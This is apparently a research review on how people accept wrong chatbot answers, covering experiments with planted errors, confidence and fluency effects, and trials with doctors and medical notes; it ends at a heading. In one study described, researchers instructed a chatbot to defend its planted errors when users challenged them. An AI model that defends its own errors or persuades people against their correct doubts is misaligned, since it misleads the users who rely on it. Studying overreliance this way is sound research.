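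One possible standard for how closely people should watch is the performance of a control group without the aid. Skitka's unaided students did the same steering and missed almost none of the six critical events, so it was possible to steer and still watch the gauges closely enough. If the students with the aid had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the steering, their steering should have been better, but it was not significantly better. They didn't find the task any easier, either. This suggests they missed more events by watching less and gained little in return. The evidence is not conclusive, because a small improvement in steering could have gone undetected, and because it makes some sense to watch less when an aid announces 94% of events.

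Alberdi and colleagues (2009) have a similar objection to the word "over-reliance". They think it suggests a misunderstanding of why people make these errors and may encourage remedies, such as training, that address only some of the causes. The objection is weaker here because this report uses "overreliance" only to mean accepting wrong output. But a count of accepted errors doesn't show whether people were distracted, unsuspicious or unable to tell that the output was wrong, and each problem would need a different remedy.

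### From gauges to chatbot answers

Much of this research applies to people reading a chatbot's answers. Wickens and colleagues tested people who received several pieces of good advice before a bad one, which is a normal experience for chatbot users. Someone who gets ten sound answers about medicines and is then wrongly told to take paracetamol doses three hours apart is in much the same position. Skitka's results also suggest that a general warning that chatbots make mistakes will not be enough, since her students had been given a similar warning about their aid.

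The findings about competing tasks are harder to apply. Participants in the 1993 study caught almost every failure when monitoring was their only task, but they were looking for a visible fault on an engine display and had learned what one looked like. A person with a headache who asks one question may also have nothing else to do but read the answer, but nothing in the sentence about doses marks "three hours" as out of range. Undivided attention is therefore much less protection against a wrong statement than against a fault on a gauge. Many users don't have undivided attention anyway, because they consult a chatbot while writing a report or dealing with a customer.

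Timing also differs. Students in Skitka's experiment had ten seconds to respond to the gauges, while an AI answer stays on the screen and can be reread. Complacency in the 1993 experiment took about 20 minutes to develop, longer than most people spend on one answer. But someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year has far longer to lose the habit of checking than those participants, whose sessions totaled two hours.

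The finding that missing advice does less harm than wrong advice may not apply to chatbots. When the aid in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues gave no advice, participants still had a problem to diagnose and could diagnose it themselves. But nothing in the paracetamol answer prompts a reader to look for the missing warning about flu remedies.

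## Experiments with chatbots made to give wrong answers

When someone accepts a chatbot's answer in everyday use, researchers often can't tell whether the answer was right. In an experiment, they can make the chatbot give wrong answers to chosen questions and count how many people accept them.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments of this kind with a total of 1,372 people. Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this type, a cup and saucer cost $22 together, and the cup costs $20 more than the saucer. The saucer costs $1, but many people say $2.

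Most participants could consult a chatbot in a window beside each puzzle. It ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong answer to each puzzle, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory, 238 with an AI assistant and 121 without. Those with the assistant consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

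The assistant was wrong about half the time, so people who had it solved roughly 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than people solved alone. Skitka's flight experiment had a similar result. If the rates in Shaw and Nave's experiment held at other levels of reliability, people would have been better off without the assistant only if it was wrong more than about 64% of the time.

Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident than the rest.

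Some of the people who followed a wrong answer would have given it without the assistant. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened the chat, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of those puzzles (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People followed the wrong advice on 79.8% of the puzzles where they opened the chat, so by this rough estimate, they would probably have got about two-thirds of the puzzles where they followed it wrong anyway. The assistant still didn't help them on those puzzles, and it may have made them more confident in the mistake.

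Participants who overrode a wrong answer did not necessarily object to it in the chat, so probably more than 79.8% of the wrong answers went unflagged.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones. In signal detection terms, these are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and they give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 1.1. Participants were therefore poor at telling wrong answers from right ones and leaned strongly towards accepting answers.

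Greater suspicion alone would not have helped the participants much. They judged about 56% of the answers correctly. Someone equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but with no bias toward accepting or rejecting them, would have judged about 62% correctly, rejecting about 62% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones. To improve much more, the participants would have had to get better at recognising wrong answers, for example by solving the puzzle themselves.

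Their lean towards acceptance was not obviously unreasonable either. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, their criterion would have been about right for an assistant that was wrong a third of the time. Participants who relied on their everyday experience of chatbots may well have expected fewer errors than that.

These calculations rest on several assumptions:

- The evidence people had about right and wrong answers followed two normal curves with the same spread.
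- All participants can be treated as one reader. They surely differed in how suspicious they were, and pooling such people tends to make sensitivity look lower than it is.
- People overrode an answer because they thought it was wrong.
- The puzzles on which people opened the chat were typical. They may have opened it mostly when they were stuck, which is when they would have been worst at judging its answer.

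### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave interpret their results as evidence of cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and deliberation. For example, someone might ask a chatbot whether they can afford a car and accept the reply without thinking about it. Shaw and Nave distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but goes on reasoning, as when someone adds up a budget on a calculator and notices that the total looks far too high.

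Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission. They describe surrender as a broader dependence in which the person stops deliberating altogether. The difference is small, and surrender could be seen as an extreme form of automation bias. They add that surrender isn't always irrational, since deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy.

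Shaw and Nave measured surrender using every case in the three experiments where a participant consulted the assistant on a puzzle and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these cases the participant followed the wrong answer, which they counted as surrender. In 19.7% the participant overrode it and solved the puzzle, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1% the participant overrode it and was still wrong.

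The experiments assigned these labels based on people's answers and did not observe how they thought. A person who worked carefully through the cup-and-saucer puzzle, arrived at $2 and then saw the assistant confirm it would count as having surrendered. Critics called the concept of complacency circular, and the same criticism applies here. The 73.2% is a sound measure of overreliance, but it is unknown how many of those people had stopped thinking.

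Differences between people offer some support for Shaw and Nave's interpretation. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. One would expect this pattern if many people were skipping the reasoning, but also if some couldn't solve the puzzles.

### Time pressure, pay and feedback

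In the second experiment, 485 people had the assistant for every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without the assistant, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without the limit, so time pressure did not make them consult the assistant more.

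Shaw and Nave looked separately at the 315 people who opened the chat at least twice. Without a time limit, they solved 80.0% of puzzles when the assistant was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With the limit, the figures were 71.3% and 12.1%. The limit lowered their accuracy by eight or nine points in both cases, and there was no reliable sign that it made them less selective about which advice they followed. Even with the limit, people given a right answer did much better than people who worked alone without a limit.

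The third experiment tested whether people could be made more careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers that they consulted, while the group without pay or feedback overrode 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% versus 87.6%.

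By the same signal detection calculation as before, sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, while the criterion fell only from about 1.0 to 0.8. Pay and feedback therefore seem to have improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones more than they increased suspicion. This is probably because people worked harder on the puzzles, since their accuracy without the assistant also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. In the Moses experiments, by contrast, telling students to look for errors made them more suspicious but no better at telling which items contained errors.

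Wrong advice still lowered accuracy considerably. Participants with pay and feedback solved 45.5% of the puzzles where the assistant was set to be wrong, about 19 percentage points below their accuracy on the puzzle they did alone. For the other participants, the gap was about 12 points. Each person did only one puzzle alone, so the difference between these gaps may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that pay and feedback made the gap smaller.

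The participants who had pay also had feedback, so this experiment can't establish which of them helped. Other researchers have tested the two separately.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

People who doubt an answer may also decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

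The researchers chose questions that a small language model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment (1a in the table below), participants could ask the model each question directly. In the next three, they could ask to see one of three answers the researchers had saved from the model. In the last experiment, a saved answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

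| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

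With the AI, people almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had asked for its answer. They answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers, so the advice must have led them to answer wrongly on some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as on ones they would have declined. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it, on a 100-point scale, among unpaid participants. Fewer people declined in that experiment even without the AI, perhaps because being asked to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

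Most unpaid participants seem to have copied the AI. The paper's supplement lists the 18 saved answers, and at least two contain something the researchers' answer key accepts. One described the turtle as green, and another described a football team's shirts as white. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 11%, close to the unpaid participants' 7 to 11%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. If they believed that chatbots are usually right, they had a good reason to stop saying "I don't know" when a chatbot gave an answer. The experiments show how much weight people gave to the AI's answers, but not that giving them this weight was unreasonable given what people knew. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether advice that is usually right would reduce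 "I don't know" responses by the same amount.

Paying people for accuracy had modest effects. In experiment 2, people asked for the AI's answer on 4.93 of the six questions when paid and 5.44 when not. In experiment 3, which reminded them of the payment rule at every question, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Pay raised the accuracy of people with AI by five to seven points in all three experiments that offered it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of pay on people's willingness to decline, but found no evidence that it did.

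Even paid participants relied on the AI far more than was in their interest. At the rates in experiment 3, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, a person without it would lose about 3 cents, and a person who declined every question would lose nothing.

Money also had little effect in the Moses experiments. The larger improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment may therefore have come more from feedback than from pay. However, effort could also help people solve Shaw and Nave's puzzles, whereas it can't help someone name the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

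### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that it was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

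When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues found no benefit from a good record when participants got no feedback. In that condition, the model that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

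The models were also about as persuasive when they argued for a false answer as for a true one, except when participants were already very confident. This fits the low sensitivity in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The researchers had chosen questions that people found hard and felt unsure about, and participants had only five conversations in which to get to know an assistant. Even so, the results suggest that someone who never finds out which answers were wrong may go on trusting a very poor source. For example, a person who takes paracetamol an hour too early will probably feel fine and never learn of the mistake.

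### Errors planted in longer tasks

The wrong answers in these experiments were short and complete, such as a number or a colour. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted smaller errors in longer work. They recruited 77 people from two universities for three tasks, each with a 15-minute limit:

- In the first, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with a chatbot's help and once without. The chatbot recommended a wrong ranking.
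- In the second, they summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summaries contained 11 altered details, such as that sneezing flushes out "cells" when the article said "particulates".
- In the third, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 false claims planted in the chatbot's advice, including wrong admission prices.

The chatbot ran on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and had instructions to defend its errors if anyone challenged them. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance by counting the planted errors left in each participant's finished work. For the survival task, they compared each person's rankings with and without the chatbot.

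They also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, divided the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, and used software to group similar segments. Of the 154 groups it found, they kept 54 that gave consistent results on data held back for testing, and 18 of those were associated with notably high or low overreliance. From these they described five patterns:

1. When planning the trip, people who overrelied copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Those who relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
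2. People who relied less often began by reading the task or article before turning to the chatbot. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
3. In the survival task, people who overrelied went back to the chatbot's answer for each item. Those who relied less read it once and then completed the ranking on their own.
4. When summarising the article, people who overrelied scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while others corrected individual words and phrases.
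5. In the survival task, some people who overrelied paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then accepted it anyway.

The first and fourth patterns result partly from how the study measured errors, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before any error can spread. It could help people by giving them expectations to compare the chatbot's answer with, as some participants described doing. But careful people may both read more and catch more errors, so the study can't establish that reading first would help anyone else.

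The fifth pattern, which involved only nine people, shows that a person can flag an error and still rely on it. These people asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", which count as flags, yet they ended up accepting the error. One of them wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". This chatbot had instructions not to give way when challenged, and one that did give way might have produced fewer such cases.

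The conditions also encouraged copying. Liu and colleagues made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish in time, told them to use it, and warned that their pay might be reduced if they didn't take the experiment seriously. Some of the apparent overreliance may have been a sensible response to the time limit.

### How far the results apply to ordinary use

Ordinary chatbots are wrong much less often than the ones in these experiments. If people noticed the extra errors and became warier, the experiments would understate how readily people accept an error in everyday use. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that people without feedback barely adjust, so the high error rate may have had little effect on how readily they accepted errors. The error rate does greatly affect how useful the advice is overall. Based on the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment,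 people whose assistant was wrong 5% of the time would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone.

Some of the models are also weaker than those people now use. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's car, but often answered the others correctly. People get wrong answers less often from better models, but those answers are no easier to recognise.

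Most of the planted errors also concerned exactly what participants had asked about. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists earlier experiments that likewise used incorrect answers or suggestions, on subjects such as nutrition and medical information. If the research on partial matching is a guide, a wrong detail in the background of a long answer is probably easier to miss, though the reader may never act on it. Only the study by Liu and colleagues used background errors, and it measured what people left in their work, which is not quite the same as what they believed.

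Shaw and Nave's puzzles can be solved by thought alone but invite a particular mistake, so the assistant's wrong answer often matched a participant's first guess. Few people could have worked out the answers to the film questions, but the wrong answers weren't especially tempting. Someone asking about doses of paracetamol is in a similar position to the people asked about films, except that they can look at the packet. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether theirs looked anything up. The high acceptance rates therefore come from people who had mostly their own knowledge to go on, and are weak evidence of how often people with a good source nearby would use it.

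The stakes were also small. In the film experiments, replacing a wrong answer with a right one was worth 20 cents. That covers one minute of searching for someone who values their time at $12 an hour, so accepting the AI's answer could be reasonable even if they doubted it. The risk of a wrong dose or a wrong figure in a contract would justify far more checking, but none of these experiments tested whether people would do it.

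## Experiments on how an answer's form affects acceptance

The same mistake can appear in a short or long answer, with or without reasons, and in a curt or friendly tone. Some experiments vary these features and measure how readily people accept the answer. The most informative experiments include both right and wrong answers, because only then can they distinguish a change in people's general willingness to accept answers from a change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

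### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people how three language models, all now outdated, answered exam and trivia questions. Each person estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right. They could read the model's explanation but could not see its internal confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer.

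In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations as the models normally wrote them. They rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time. If the ratings follow normal curves, these figures correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about their errors that their explanations did not convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

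In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The longest typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers when the explanation was longer, and also when the model sounded surer. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings put the right answer above the wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest, which is not a reliable difference.

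The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where they happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. In those cases, people's ratings were closer to the true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence.

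Judging the model's answers better did not help people answer the questions themselves. In the exam experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A reader may correctly suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that people caught the most errors in medium-length answers. They asked 24 professionals to judge a chatbot's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. Seven of the answers reached the wrong conclusion. The estimates below come from their statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

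| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 28% (15–47%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% (7–46%) |

This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The researchers sorted the 15 answers by length afterwards, rather than writing long and short versions of each. Each group had just over two wrong answers on average, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations for the same questions, so their finding that extra length increases confidence but not discernment deserves more weight.

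Friedman's study introduced errors by changing only the answers' conclusions, so each wrong conclusion conflicted with the reasoning above it. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But even with medium-length answers, participants missed almost half of the errors.

### Explanations

An explanation could help a reader catch an error by exposing a bad step, or it could just make the answer more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each answered eight factual questions with the help of prepared answers, half of them wrong, from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether the answers came with an explanation and whether they included links to sources.

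In answers without links, an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the study used questions that most people get wrong, so these rates are not typical. Explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% said they would ask one without an explanation, and 27.6% with one. Asking a follow-up question is one of the easier ways to discover an error, so an explanation may reduce flagging even among people it does not fully convince.

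Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two-thirds, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain some of the difference.

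This fits the cost-benefit theory proposed by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. But about seven in ten people still accepted answers that the accompanying explanations contradicted, even though comparing 213 million with 430 million takes only a few seconds. Most false explanations probably give readers less help in spotting an error. For example, an explanation that paracetamol wears off after three hours would support the wrong interval between doses without giving the reader any reason to question it.

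### Fluency and references

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how fluent, detailed answers affect the people assessing them. Over three rounds, three evaluators from the research team judged four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. Two other researchers also assessed the answers, then examined the evaluators' scores and comments.

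The evaluators tended to reward long answers and large numbers of references, even when the references were poor or irrelevant. One chatbot, when asked to plan a trip to Japan in mid-May, suggested three cherry blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms have usually finished by then. Evaluators rarely reported misplaced information of this kind. Some questions in the last round were about things that did not exist. Gemini correctly answered that there was no UNESCO charter on AI education, but then listed changes that UNESCO had made in the field. The researchers considered this misleading speculation, but none of the three evaluators objected to it.

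These examples show that informed people can overlook errors in polished answers, but they don't show that the polish was the cause. The researchers did not compare the same error in fluent and clumsy versions, and long answers also contained more to check. The study had three evaluators and did not measure an effect, so it is more useful for describing what people miss than for estimating how often they miss it. Song and Schwarz isolated fluency better by printing questions in fonts that were easy or hard to read, but their experiments did not involve chatbots.

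### Conversational manner

In Liao and Sundar's experiment in *Chat but Verify*, 477 people sent one health question to what they thought was a new AI assistant, which gave them false information. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a report for Penn State University, says that people found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made claims as implausible as ginger being more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational manner weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch.

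They also tested four ways of offering verification: a small warning icon, a button that people had to click before continuing, a button they could click if they wished, and nothing. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, which would exaggerate the optional button's benefit. McVerry gives no effect sizes. Because the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment can't show whether a chatty manner makes people worse at spotting errors or more trusting of everything.

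In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of asking users questions before answering, and they included correct answers. Each of the 180 participants received a plan for each of three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each plan was three paragraphs long, about 200 words in total. One of the three plans was sound, and the other two each broke one requirement that remained visible beside the chat. For example, someone who preferred to install a lock themselves might get a plan that let them do so but had a two-week delivery time, when the lock had to be in place within one week.

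People who answered questions first accepted 52% of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39% among those who went straight to the plan. They also accepted more of the sound plans (76% versus 61%) and spent less time reviewing each plan (an average of 55 seconds versus 81). They did not report higher trust in the assistant, so a survey of trust would not have shown the change in behaviour.

Clarifying questions, like explanations, increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. By the signal detection calculation used for Shaw and Nave's experiments, clarifying questions raised the criterion from about 0 to 0.4, and explanations in the experiment by Kim and colleagues raised it from about 0.6 to 0.9, while d′ changed by less than 0.2 in both cases. Both features therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept answers without making errors much harder to recognise.

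But reduced suspicion may not explain all of the change in Zheng's experiment. People who answered questions received plans that suited their stated preferences, while the assistant guessed the preferences of those who didn't. A wrong guess gave people another reason to reject a plan, whether or not it contained an error. People named the error in writing on 30% of faulty plans when they had answered questions and 38% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

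### Partly right and wholly wrong answers

Few experiments directly test whether people accept a partly right answer more readily than a wholly wrong one. The closest is *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), in which 419 people rated genuine answers as most truthful, followed by answers with minor hallucinations and then those with major ones. Their likes, dislikes and shares followed the same pattern.

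This suggests that people accept answers with small errors more easily, but it does not prove that they overlook those errors. An answer with a minor error is more accurate than one with a major error, so a reader who spotted every error could give the same ranking. To distinguish between these explanations, an experiment would have to ask people which statement was false.

An answer with many errors also gives readers more chances to notice a problem. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of noticing any one error. They would then notice at least one error in 83% of answers that contained five (1 − 0.7⁵). Partly right answers would therefore be accepted more often than mostly wrong ones, even if the true statements around an error did nothing to hide it. To find out whether true statements do make an error more believable, researchers would need to show the same false sentence to some readers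 among mostly true statements and to others among mostly false ones, which none of the experiments described here did.

There is better evidence that small errors can do harm. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an American experiment in which a chatbot included slight misinformation in its conversations. Participants then had more false memories and fewer correct ones. People may therefore still remember an unflagged error as true after the conversation ends.

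Where an error falls within an answer also matters. When Zheng's assistant asked questions first, people accepted 60% of the plans with an error on a topic they had discussed and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They named the error in writing for 23% of the first group of plans and 37% of the second. The plans matched people's preferences only on the topics they had discussed, which might explain some of the difference in acceptance but is less likely to explain the difference in how often they named the error. Having just told the assistant what they wanted, people may have seen their preference in the paragraph and looked no further, which resembles the partial matching in the Moses illusion.

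The kind of error may also matter. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one plan that broke a stated requirement and another that misreported a source. Six people identified the broken requirement and only one identified the factual error. Participants could find the broken requirement by looking at the list beside the chat, but had to open a source to find the factual error. The study is too small to be sure the difference is real, but it would be expected if people rarely make the check that takes more effort.

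Some participants also seem to have noticed errors without flagging them. After the main experiment, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had seen it. Those who said they had seen an error had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time and named the error in writing only 72% of the time. Some may have believed in hindsight that they had noticed more than they did.

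None of these experiments compared false statements with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) made that comparison for AI systems that grade clinical notes, and found that they detected omissions much less well. A system built to check notes for accuracy scored 0.886 at detecting added or altered content but 0.518 at detecting omissions. A grader that used a checklist of about 25 items, drawn up from the transcript, scored higher on omissions (0.647) but lower on false content (0.744). These results may not apply to people, though omissions give human readers little to notice either.

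## Trials with doctors, patients, consultants and programmers

The people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles and film questions had little relevant knowledge and not much at stake. Some studies have instead tested professionals, who know their subject, on tasks close to their daily work. Medicine has the most trials, and several of them test members of the public who need medical advice and can't easily judge it.

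### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) plan a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors were given the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them, while the other half were given a set in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

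Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. Those with the flawed set scored 73.3% and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference between the group averages.

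The averages also include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, doctors with flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). The researchers' adjusted estimate of the difference was larger, at 18.3 points, which would put the figure at about 54%. By either estimate, these doctors got many fewer diagnoses right because of the errors, but they still got more than half of the affected cases right. The errors misled them despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

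Every doctor had ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether advice with errors in half the cases is worse than no advice. An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors' median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which is not a reliable difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have ignored or failed to obtain a good deal of correct advice. If doctors neglect good advice and also follow bad advice, their problem is telling the two apart, not simply trusting AI too much.

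Planted errors can also fall on cases that doctors would normally get right, whereas natural errors tend to fall on hard ones. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a trial from before ChatGPT, gave some doctors an AI-generated list of possible diagnoses. The list omitted the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Doctors without the list diagnosed only 38.6% of those cases correctly, compared with 72.7% of the cases where the list included the correct diagnosis. Doctors with the incorrect list got 30.7% of the hard cases right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doctors had less accuracy to lose on these cases than on the ones in the Pakistani trial. Planted errors may therefore overstate how much harm each mistake does, even if they fairly estimate how often doctors miss one.

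All three trials used written cases, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on AI support for diagnosis also comes from written cases. In a real consultation, a doctor has less time to think about an AI suggestion but can ask the patient another question, which might expose a wrong one.

### Clinical notes with something missing

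Diagnosis trials mostly concern false statements, but *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026), a Yale study that Axios reported, dealt with naturally occurring omissions. An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and writes the medical note. All 104 first-year students at Yale's medical school examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note on the consultation. 47 of them volunteered to read an AI scribe's note on the same consultation and then revise their own.

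The section on the patient's main complaint should include how long the symptom has lasted, but only 8 of the 47 AI notes gave the duration there. After students read the AI notes, the number whose own version of this section was fully acceptable fell from 21 to 16, and the number whose version was unacceptable rose from 3 to 7. The other nine sections barely changed.

Most of the students therefore did not let the AI's omission damage their note, and 26 of them agreed that the AI had left out important details. The decline in the one section is also weak evidence of automation bias. The researchers tested ten sections without adjusting for the number of tests, and the decline only just reached the usual threshold (P = 0.05). If the AI notes had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one result that strong (1 − 0.95¹⁰). However, chance is a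 less convincing explanation because the AI notes had a known fault in the section that declined.

The students had already written their own notes, so they could compare the AI's version with them. In most hospitals the AI's note comes first. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot closer to that arrangement, covering 100 hospital admissions. Residents, who are qualified doctors in specialist training, edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the doctor-written ones, yet the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones. The residents probably left errors that they should have corrected, though good writing can also reduce the need for editing. The hospital and the Yale classroom differed in other ways too, so the pilot can't isolate the effect of reading the AI's draft first.

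### Members of the public rating medical answers

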